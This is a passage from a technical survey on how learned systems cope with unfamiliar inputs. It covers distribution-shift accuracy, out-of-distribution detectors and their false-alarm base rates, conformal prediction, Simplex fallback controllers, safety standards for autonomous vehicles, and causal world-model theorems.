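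The points form a straight line only after a change of scale. Let z be an accuracy expressed in standard deviations of the bell curve, so that 95% becomes 1.64. In a simple theoretical model, Miller and colleagues proved that

z_new ≈ (α/γ) · z_familiar

where α is the factor by which the shift weakens the signal and γ the factor by which it increases the noise. With α/γ = 0.7, as in one of their simulations, the relationship gives:

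| Familiar accuracy | New accuracy | New errors per familiar error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 15 |

Improving a system's accuracy in familiar conditions also improves its accuracy in new ones, but by less and less. Reducing the error rate in familiar conditions tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, reduces the error rate in new conditions only about 3.4-fold.

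The pattern has exceptions that matter for safety. On the tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Strong augmentation narrowed this range but did not remove it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better accuracy in familiar conditions do worse elsewhere. The scanner's mark has this effect too, because the more patients a model gets right at A by relying on the mark, the less useful it is at C. Developers therefore cannot rely on the pattern without testing some models in the new conditions.

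### Large pretrained models and fine-tuning

Most developers now start from a model that someone else has pretrained on a very large dataset. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. One widely used family of pretrained models, CLIP, learned by matching hundreds of millions of web images to their captions.

Pretraining has helped more than any of the specialised methods. On PACS, a DomainBed data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy in 2020. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 96.7% for ordinary training of a simple classifier on features from a CLIP model, and 96.8% for a specialised method that also uses a description of the image's style. The set-ups differ, but pretraining clearly helped far more than the specialised method did. Specialised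 training helped some mid-sized models more.

PACS may be an easy case for models trained on the web, which is full of cartoons and sketches. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, separated test images by how well pretraining had already taught the model to match them to their correct labels. They then compared a range of methods on five DomainBed data sets:

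| Model | Images learned well in pretraining | Images learned poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Best single specialised method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that included the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Part of this result comes from the method itself, because the researchers sorted images by the model's own earlier performance. Some of the poorly learned images are also harder for any model, as the bottom row shows. But difficulty does not explain the whole result. On poorly learned photographs from wildlife cameras, no method exceeded 25%, while a model that had trained on the test domain reached 83%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what pretraining provided and learn little that is new and general from fine-tuning.

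Fine-tuning can also destroy robustness that a model already had. Hwang and colleagues took eight unusual image collections, including sketches, cartoons and distorted photographs. For each collection, they fine-tuned a model on it and tested the model on the other seven. The table shows the average accuracy of three CLIP models that differ in the size of their pretraining data.

| Pretraining images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
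|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| 400 million | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| 2 billion | 48.7% | 15.7% |

Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning sharply reduced the robustness of CLIP models and their variants, but not of models that had learned from labelled images. The model with the most pretraining data was the most robust before fine-tuning and the least robust afterwards. The loss was worse when the fine-tuning set was small, which is a concern for safety-critical work, where developers often have few examples of the conditions they care about.

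The size of the loss depends heavily on how developers fine-tune the model. For one model, a different optimiser with a very small learning rate reduced the loss from 38.1 points to 4.8. Training only the last layer reduced it to 2.0 points, though models generally learn the new task less well that way. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones also helped, but less. The loss is therefore largely avoidable, but a developer who tests only on the new task would not notice it.

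### Can enough data make everything familiar?

The success of pretraining supports the argument that, if training data are broad enough, a system will meet hardly anything unfamiliar and won't need a special method for novelty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made a related point when they questioned why a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, since in practice a developer would collect and label some cartoons. The motor-fault results show how well that can work.

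The argument is weakest for combinations. In the earlier example, 20 road conditions each occur independently in 5% of scenes. A developer who wants about 100 examples of every set of four conditions needs 16 million scenes, and about 1 in 390 scenes will still be uncovered because they have five or more conditions. Covering every set of five takes 320 million scenes and leaves about 1 in 3,000 uncovered. Each step requires 20 times as much data and reduces the uncovered share only about eightfold. Adding conditions to the list makes the number of combinations grow faster still.

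This calculation assumes the worst case, that a model must learn every combination separately. A model that has learned to handle rain and to handle police cars may need no examples of both together, unless the two interact. The range of conditions a model can handle therefore depends on both how much data it has seen and how well it combines what it has learned.

Past data cannot cover some situations, however much of it there is. For example, price patterns change once funds trade on them, and some kinds of reactor accident have never happened.

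Broad training data also make robustness harder to measure. Teterwak and colleagues note that the supposedly new domains in a test may already appear in the hundreds of millions of images used for pretraining, and they cite work showing that such contamination substantially affects results. They classed most of the clip art in one DomainBed data set as well learned, probably because clip art is common on the web. The best single method scored 78.1% on the whole benchmark, but 84.7% on well-learned images and 57.1% on the rest. Wang's trading experiments had a similar problem, since the model could partly remember the price movements it was supposed to predict.

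Overlap between pretraining and test images is a problem when people use the test score as evidence that the model will cope with something absent from its training. It does not matter to someone who only needs to classify clip art, because the model can do that. Checking for similar images in the pretraining data does not fully solve the problem. Teterwak and colleagues found each test image's nearest match among 400 million pretraining images, but the closeness of the match predicted accuracy only weakly. How well the model had learned to connect the image with its label predicted accuracy much better.

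A fairer test uses inputs that did not exist when the training data were collected, or that rarely appear on the web. The second kind is common in safety-critical work. The web contains millions of sketches but very few instrument readings from a reactor whose core is melting, so high accuracy on sketches is weak evidence of how a model would interpret those readings.

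## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back to a safe state

Broader training makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, but some will still occur. Engineers can limit the harm by using software to detect those inputs in time and switching the system to safer behaviour. A detector scores how unusual an input looks and, when the score crosses a threshold, triggers an action such as a warning, a lower speed or a full stop.

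### A van that slowed down when it could not redraw the road

Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, from the early 1990s, describes a neural network that steered a test van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. The network trained for about three minutes on several hundred images while a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

The network had two outputs, a steering direction and a reconstruction of the image it had just received. All the information passed through a small layer of units, too few to store every detail of 960 pixels. During training, these units came to encode whatever appeared often in the images, such as road edges and lane markings. When the camera showed a fork or an extra lane, the reconstruction came out distorted. The score for unfamiliarity was 1 − ρ, where

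ρ = (mean(I·R) − mean(I)·mean(R)) / (σ_I σ_R)

is the correlation between the image I and its reconstruction R, and each σ is a standard deviation across the pixels. Pomerleau chose correlation because it stays the same when the whole picture gets brighter or gains contrast, which can happen on a familiar road.

Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and widened to two. The score rose and fell with the steering error, measured against a person's steering, with a correlation of 0.92. The van drove more slowly when the score was high. He also ran several networks side by side, each trained on one type of road, and steered with whichever network reconstructed the image best. With this arrangement the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

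The 0.92 comes from one short stretch of road and a small network with very narrow training. A larger network can learn to compress and redraw almost any image, which makes the score uninformative. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, says designers have to control the network's capacity carefully and very few people manage it.

Reconstruction error also doesn't distinguish differences that matter to the task from those that don't. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would produce a high reconstruction error, although it has no bearing on collisions. The paper's method converts an unfamiliar image into several similar images of the kind seen in training and predicts the risk of collision for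 each. The predictions agree if only the ceiling is unusual, but a strange obstacle should make the converted images differ, and therefore the predictions too. In tests with simulated and real data, this gave a better trade-off between avoiding crashes and letting the robot run than earlier methods did. The method is not guaranteed to work, because the conversion may itself go wrong on a strange image.

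### Confidence, distance and energy scores

Most later detectors reuse the classifier that already performs the task. Let z be the features in the network's last internal layer, and let ℓ_k be the score, or logit, that the network computes from z for class k. The probability of class k is then p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j).

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | max_k p_k | Low |
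| Maximum logit | max_k ℓ_k | Low |
| Energy (sign reversed) | log Σ_k e^(ℓ_k) | Low |
| Nearest neighbour | min_i ‖z − z_i‖ over training examples i | High |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_k √((z − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_k)) | High |

In the last row, μ_k is the average feature vector for class k, and S describes how the features vary together. A departure of a given size counts for more in directions where the training examples hardly vary.

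The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which does not affect confidence. Suppose the dry-weather camera gives "clear road" a logit of 9 and "obstacle" a logit of 4 on an ordinary image, and logits of 5 and 0 on a strange one. Confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so it is 99.3% for both images. The energy score is 9.01 for the ordinary image and 5.01 for the strange one, so a threshold of 7 would separate them.

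Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Dietterich reports an experiment in which a network was trained on 80 categories of small photographs and then given images from 20 new ones. Maximum logit scored 0.72 and confidence 0.67, while two outlier detectors based on distance or isolation in feature space scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing.

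Dietterich's explanation is that training pushes images of known categories outwards from the centre of the feature space. Images of new categories activate few of the learned features, so they stay near the centre, where an outlier detector is least likely to flag them. He concludes that networks of this type respond to missing familiar features but not to new ones. An elephant with wings would still count as an elephant, while an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree might count as new. By the same reasoning, a car's detector could treat a lorry with a steel beam sticking out of its side as familiar.

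### One true alarm in 530

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. A common measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, measured this rate for three detectors on four networks trained on small photographs in ten categories. It ranged from 46% to 72% when the unfamiliar inputs were other photographs, and from 10% to 67% when they were images of house numbers.

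Random noise should be the easiest unfamiliar input to detect, and on one network the detector had a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% for it. On another network, VGG-16, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.055, so it ranked noise as more familiar than a real photograph about 94% of the time. A threshold that works for one network and one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore be useless for another.

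Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on only 5% of familiar ones, and that 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million inputs, it would raise 95 correct alarms on the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 49,995 false alarms on the 999,900 familiar ones, so only about 1 alarm in 530 would be correct. If it checked ten camera images a second, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. At 46%, the best false-alarm rate on other photographs in Henriksson's tests, about 1 alarm in 4,900 would be correct.

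Requiring three alarms in a row helps, but much less than it would if errors were independent, because errors on consecutive camera images are related. With independent errors, the detector would catch 86% of unfamiliar inputs and raise a false alarm 1 time in 8,000, and about 41% of its alarms would be right.

The total number of alarms can show that conditions have changed even when individual alarms are uninformative. Among 1,000 familiar images taken far enough apart to be independent, the detector should raise about 50 alarms, give or take 7. If it raises 120 on the same number of images in a new city, conditions have almost certainly changed, and engineers can investigate before they know which images were unfamiliar.

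### Limits on what a detector can learn

Detectors are trained on familiar inputs but have to recognise unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as the familiar training data grow, whichever of the possible distributions the unfamiliar inputs come from. They proved that detection is not learnable without restrictions on those distributions.

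An example with a single number as input shows the difficulty. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything up to 1 and makes no errors. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, that detector is wrong half the time, and the best one rejects everything above 0.9, for an error rate of 5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which detector is better. Since unfamiliar inputs could lie in any tenth of the range, a detector that had to catch them wherever they lie would have to reject everything.

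Fang and colleagues (2022) found that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result under a looser definition of learning, disproving a conjecture from the earlier paper. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be familiar or unfamiliar.

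Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results rely on extra assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one, it is enough to accept an input only when it lies within τ of a training example. This rule, which is the nearest-neighbour score with a threshold of τ, never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data happen to have properties like these.

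The theorems show that a detector's success depends on assumptions about what new inputs will be like, and familiar data alone cannot confirm those assumptions. The theorems do not show that detectors fail in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Safety depends on whether the system's answer is right, and how familiar the input is gives only a rough guide to that. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that was 93.7% accurate on ordinary photographs, 80.4% on brightened ones and 55.2% on still brighter ones. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become unfamiliar. A detector that rejected all the moderately brightened ones would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

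Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they knew which set each image came from. Across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar images, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse on altered photographs than on new categories.

The detector would probably miss a far larger share of failures in service, where unfamiliar inputs are much rarer than in these tests. In the earlier example of a system that fails on 1 in 100 familiar demands, unfamiliar demands cause at most about 9% of the failures, so even a perfect detector would miss the other 91% or more.

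The researchers therefore want engineers to judge monitors by how many wrong answers they reject, a test they call out-of-model-scope detection. The choice of test matters because the two tests ranked six monitors differently. The new test also suggests fitting a monitor only to the training examples that the network classified correctly, which raised the share of errors one monitor caught from 75% to 77%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same test to study how to set thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes it in a framework for cameras that help aircraft land.

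This is a better measure of a monitor, but it needs examples with known right answers. Developers have many of these for familiar conditions but few or none for unforeseen ones, so the test is least informative about the conditions that are their main concern.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

A system can also give several possible answers when it is unsure. A prediction set is a list of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model:

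1. Engineers take labelled examples that the model did not train on and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. They find the cut-off that most of these scores fall below. With 99 examples and a target of 95%, it is the 95th smallest score.
3. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99 example scores, however poor the model is. With a cut-off of 0.9, the camera's set includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%. An image rated 97% "clear road" gets only that answer, while an image rated 85% gets both answers, so the car can slow down.

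The lung-scan model's guarantee fails when the distribution changes. With a 90% target at the training hospital, the cut-off is about 0.14. The model always gives its preferred diagnosis a probability of at least 86%, so every set contains only that diagnosis. The sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients at the training hospital but only 5% at the second, although the stated guarantee is still 90%. Recalibrating with diagnoses from the second hospital would restore the guarantee by putting both diagnoses in every set. Each set would then include the right diagnosis but give the doctor no information.

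The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a 99% guarantee can hold even if every unfamiliar input gets a wrong set. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that confidence measures are generally hard to keep calibrated when conditions shift. The National Academies say that developers need to calibrate uncertainty to the conditions after deployment, but that no general method exists for complex predictions, such as the future paths of everyone around a car.

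### A learned controller with a simple backup

Engineers can also check whether the machine is about to become unsafe, rather than whether its situation is familiar. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, does this with three components, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine, while a simple safe controller stands by. A monitor selects which controller is in charge, and switches to the safe one while that controller can still prevent an accident.

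Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object, and the safe controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and v²/2a ≈ 33 metres while braking. If the monitor switches to the safe controller when the object is 44 metres away, the car stops in time, whatever the neural network was doing. The proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the brakes, so nobody has to verify the network or decide whether its inputs were familiar.

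*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground by switching to a safe controller. This controller performs a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller must be verified in advance and keeps control permanently after a switch. Later designs loosen both restrictions. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network once conditions are safe and retrains the network during operation. The paper applies it to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the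 system runs. In its case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The guarantee holds only if the measurements and physical assumptions behind it are accurate. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 110 metres to stop instead of 43. If the perception system overestimated the distance by 15 metres, the car would start braking too late and hit the object at about 13 metres per second. If the perception system did not detect the object, the monitor would never switch to the fallback.

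In a car, perception is usually the learned part, so unfamiliar inputs can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. Two copies of a network would not help much, because they tend to share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pairing to perception itself, using different algorithms or sensors that are less likely to fail together. For example, a rule that brakes for any large solid shape measured by lidar would stop for a mattress without having to recognise it, but it would also brake for some harmless objects.

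### Operating limits and the safety case

Restricting a system to its operational design domain (ODD) is the oldest way to keep it safe, but the written limits do not match the model's abilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show the difference. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also have learned another sign badly even though it was in the data. The car can avoid the Chinese sign by checking its location, and an OOD detector might flag the rare one. The badly learned sign resembles the training data, so only a monitor that predicts the model's errors has much chance of catching it.

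Developers combine such measures in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The top claim might be that a car does not hit objects lying in its lane. It would rest on claims that the cameras detect such objects in daylight, that the car recognises dusk and stops in time, and that stopping is safe on the permitted roads. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or a proof. This lets critics find the weakest claim, which for a learned system is often the one about untested conditions. Hodge and colleagues add that the case must show that the system will stay safe throughout its life, so developers have to keep checking their assumptions after deployment.

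Two standards guide this work for vehicles. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality*, covers functional insufficiencies, such as misclassifying a pedestrian, while ISO 26262 covers broken parts. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, and the British standards body BSI lists it as under review.

Henriksson and colleagues describe its process as sorting situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are safe. Developers search for unknown unsafe situations, which become known once found, and then change the design to make them safe. This makes dealing with unfamiliar situations a defined part of the engineering work. The process cannot show that the search is complete, and the statistical methods for estimating how many kinds of situation remain undiscovered have the limits described earlier.

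UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its current edition, announced in March 2023, added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). To meet the standard, developers must make a safety case. Because no person is expected to step in during normal driving, that case cannot rely on an alert driver taking over when the software fails.

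### When there is no safe way to stop

Lohn calls detection "of some but limited value" for many applications, because many highly automated systems cannot safely stop working. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger when its inputs look unfamiliar, and it still has to choose between swerving and staying in its lane. Lohn's other examples are military systems that have lost communications and cyber defences that act too fast for people to intervene.

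The extent of this limit depends on the fallback, as the base-rate example shows. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million situations are unfamiliar, and the learned system causes an accident in a tenth of those 1,000. Without a detector, there are 100 accidents. A detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar situations misses 50, which lead to 5 accidents. The number of further accidents depends on how often the fallback itself causes one. The table counts accidents in familiar situations only when a false alarm triggers the fallback.

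| Chance that the fallback causes an accident | Accidents with no false alarms | Accidents with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 506 |
| 1 in 20 | 53 | About 25,000 |

With a nearly harmless fallback, the detector prevents 90 of the 100 accidents even though almost all its alarms are false. With a fallback that goes wrong 1 time in 1,000, the same detector makes the system five times as dangerous as it would be without one. The detector would help with this fallback only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Lohn's objection and the base-rate problem are closely connected, because the harm done by false alarms depends on how safe the fallback is.

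Lohn is right that the last row describes some systems. A car that stops in a fast lane may be close to it, and robotaxis stopped in traffic have shown that halting is not always safe even on slow streets. A reactor also needs cooling long after it shuts down, so operators still have a plant to manage when a reactor network outputs "don't know".

But Lohn's example offers only a choice between carrying on and giving up, and there are options in between. Pomerleau's van slowed down in proportion to the system's uncertainty. Lohn suggests that a car could switch to radar or lidar when its camera system detects that it is unreliable, although the car would then depend on fewer sensors. A developer can use mild responses, such as easing off the accelerator, for weak alarms and keep full stops for strong ones. A fallback needs to be nearly always safer than the alternative at the moment it starts,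 and Auto GCAS meets this requirement without stopping the aircraft.

Handing control to a person works only when they have time to take over. Suppose a driver who has been reading needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. At 20 metres per second the car covers 100 metres in that time, more than twice the 43 metres in which it could have stopped by itself. A handover can work for a motorway exit two minutes ahead or a gradual change in the weather, but not for a mattress in the road. Lohn notes that driver-assistance systems can use less reliable components because a driver is available to take control, and that this benefit shrinks as automation increases. False alarms make handovers even less reliable, because a driver who got 530 alarms for each real one would soon ignore them.

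### Deployment without robust generalisation

In the first row of the table, detection and fallback reduce accidents as much as making the learned system ten times better at handling unfamiliar situations. Restricting the operating conditions multiplies that gain, since halving the number of unfamiliar situations halves the accidents they cause. For a slow vehicle on a private site, where stopping harms nobody, these measures can justify using a learned system that generalises poorly.

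The 95% figure is the weak point, because developers measure it on the kinds of unfamiliar input they have thought to collect. A new kind may get past the detector far more often, as noise did with VGG-16. If the detector caught only half of the unfamiliar situations, there would be about 55 accidents instead of 10. A detector that relies on learned features must also generalise to unfamiliar inputs, so using one moves part of the generalisation problem into the detector. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats monitors and verified backups as practical complements to testing and verification, which cannot cover everything a system will meet in an open environment.

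The safeguards that avoid this difficulty respond to quantities that simple instruments can measure. Trading halts react to prices and orders, and Auto GCAS reacts to an aircraft's height and path, whatever caused the dive. A car can likewise check its speed and its distance from the edge of a mapped road. But it has no simple instrument for detecting a child about to run out from between parked cars, and if it slowed down whenever a child might be there, it would have to drive slowly past every parked car.

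## What a robust abstraction is and what learning one requires

Suppose a car has learned about lorries only from pictures taken from behind, and then meets a trailer lying on its side across the road. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that the decision to stop should not depend on whether the car has seen a lorry at that angle. He wants a general rule, "don't run into big things", that works for familiar and unfamiliar obstacles alike. He was discussing a real crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman, whom Marcus quotes, said that the system had not trained on pictures of one, while a person would have seen that something big was in the road.

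Marcus's rule is an abstraction because it keeps what matters for the decision (something large is in the way) and drops the lorry's make, colour and angle. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes abstract knowledge as capturing the essential structure of the world and carrying over to settings other than the one where it was learned. An abstraction is robust if it still gives the right decision when the dropped details change.

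The rule is hard to apply because software has to work out from sensor readings what is big, solid and in the car's path. A cloud of steam is big but not solid, and a small brick could still burst a tyre. Researchers have proposed several things a learner needs to get this right. For example, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, count both recombining known parts and knowing what one does not know as aspects of robustness.

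### From stored facts to general programs

Abstractions differ in how many cases they cover. The AI researcher François Chollet (2023), in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, illustrates the range with programs for addition:

| Stage | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | A function that returns 4 for 2 + 2 | One sum |
| Organised knowledge | A list of answers for 2 + x | The sums on the list |
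| General model | A program that adds any two numbers | Every sum |
| Producing new models | A program that turns examples of a task into a program for it | New kinds of task |

Chollet's general program adds two binary numbers without carrying, then adds the carries, and repeats until no carries remain. For 2 + 3, which is 10 + 11 in binary, adding without carrying gives 001 and the carry is 100. Adding those gives 101, or 5, with nothing left to carry. The same steps work for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever added.

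A test on familiar inputs may not distinguish a list of answers from a program that computes them. A list of all sums of two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries. It would score 100% on a test that used only those numbers, as would a program that adds, but it has no entry for 1,001 + 1.

Palermo (2021), in *Talk Review*, summarises Chollet's scale of generalisation. Chollet calls success on new cases of a known kind of task "local generalisation". The scale ends at "extreme generalisation", which is success on new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A lung-scan model that correctly reads new scans from its own hospital generalises locally. A driver who handles an overturned trailer for the first time by thinking about its size and weight is closer to the extreme end.

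Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that its developers could not have anticipated either. Developers who foresee floods can write a rule about them even if the training data contain none. If nobody foresaw the situation, the system itself has to supply a suitable abstraction.

### Variables that keep their meaning

A general rule operates on variables, such as the distance to an obstacle, and it fails if a variable stops meaning what it meant in training. Suppose a network trained on the backs of lorries judges distance by how wide the vehicle ahead looks. This works for lorries, which are about 2.5 metres wide. But a motorcycle is about 0.8 metres wide, so at 30 metres it looks as wide as a lorry at 94 metres. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and needs 43 metres to stop would brake far too late.

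The network's variable mixes size with distance, so researchers would call it entangled. A lidar measurement of distance means the same thing for a lorry, a motorcycle or a mattress. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) argues that systems trained to predict their next observations often form entangled variables that match the underlying causes poorly, which limits the systems' robustness. People can also rely on a variable for too long, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the pressurizer level.

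Networks can form abstract variables that nobody designed. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Llama3-70B, an open language model, as it infers rules from examples. Suppose the text contains "cat dog cat", "red blue red" and then "sun moon". Components in the early layers replace each word with a role, so that each complete group becomes A B A. Those in the middle layers predict that the next role is A, and those in the later layers retrieve the word with that role, "sun". Because the rule refers to roles, it applies to words that have never appeared in such a pattern.

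Text suits this mechanism because it reaches the model already divided into units. A camera image is not divided into objects, so a driving system has to find them correctly before it can assign roles. Evidence from language models is therefore encouraging about rules but less informative about perception, where the overturned trailer caused the problem.

### Knowledge of causes

Even variables with stable meanings can mislead if the relationships between them change. Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection. The infection gives 80% of them a rash, and 10% of uninfected patients have a rash for other reasons. Then 17% of all patients have a rash, and 47% of those with a rash are infected.

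One month the share of patients with a rash rises to 45%. If an epidemic has infected half of all patients, 89% of those with a rash are infected. If a new soap has instead given a rash to a third of the patients who would not otherwise have one, only 19% of those with a rash are infected. The earlier records and the number of rashes are the same in both cases, so to respond correctly the doctor must know what causes rashes and which cause has changed.

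Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general version of this point. They measured failure by regret, the difference between the average score of an agent's decisions and the best possible average. They showed that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which variables affect which others and how strongly. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model, and at zero regret the model is exact.

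The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose a car can slow down or keep its speed. It scores 1 point for slowing on a wet road or keeping its speed on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. Rain makes the road wet 80% of the time, and engineers who can only watch the car's decisions want to find that figure.

1. They tell the car that someone will cover the road and keep it dry with probability m, and will otherwise make it rain.
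2. The probability of a wet road is then 0.8 × (1 − m), so the best decision changes from slowing down to keeping speed when this falls to 50%, at m = 0.375.
3. The engineers raise m until the decision changes, and calculate 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

If the car's decisions can score up to 0.02 points below the best, the change can come slightly early or late, and the engineers' estimate could be anywhere from 78% to 82%. Repeating the procedure with dry weather gives a different figure, which shows that rain affects the road. Richens and Everitt use the same idea to recover every variable that affects the score, including ones the agent never observes. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

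The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must cope with outside changes to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of those changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to need only part of the causal model.
- The agent's decision must not alter the conditions that determine its score. Diagnosis fits this description but steering does not. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that covers them.
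- The shifts must be changes to existing variables. A kind of object that adds a new variable falls outside the theorem.

"Must have learned" means only that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model. The agent need not store one in a recognisable form. The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. If the data are not enough to identify which variable is the cause, no training method can do so, just as scans from a single hospital were not enough to identify the reliable cue.

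A follow-up concerns new goals in a fixed environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to pursue goals with many steps must have learned to predict what its actions will cause. Their method offers the agent either-or goals. For example, it could offer a choice between making a valve close at most k times in 100 attempts and making it close more than k times, and then note the value of k at which the agent's choice changes. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

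√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the hardest goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, an outcome that occurs half the time has an error of at most 7.5 percentage points. An outcome that occurs 1 time in 1,000 has an error of at most 0.47 points, which is nearly five times its actual probability. The agent could therefore treat the rare outcome as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues point out this gap, which is a serious one for safety. They also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no such model.

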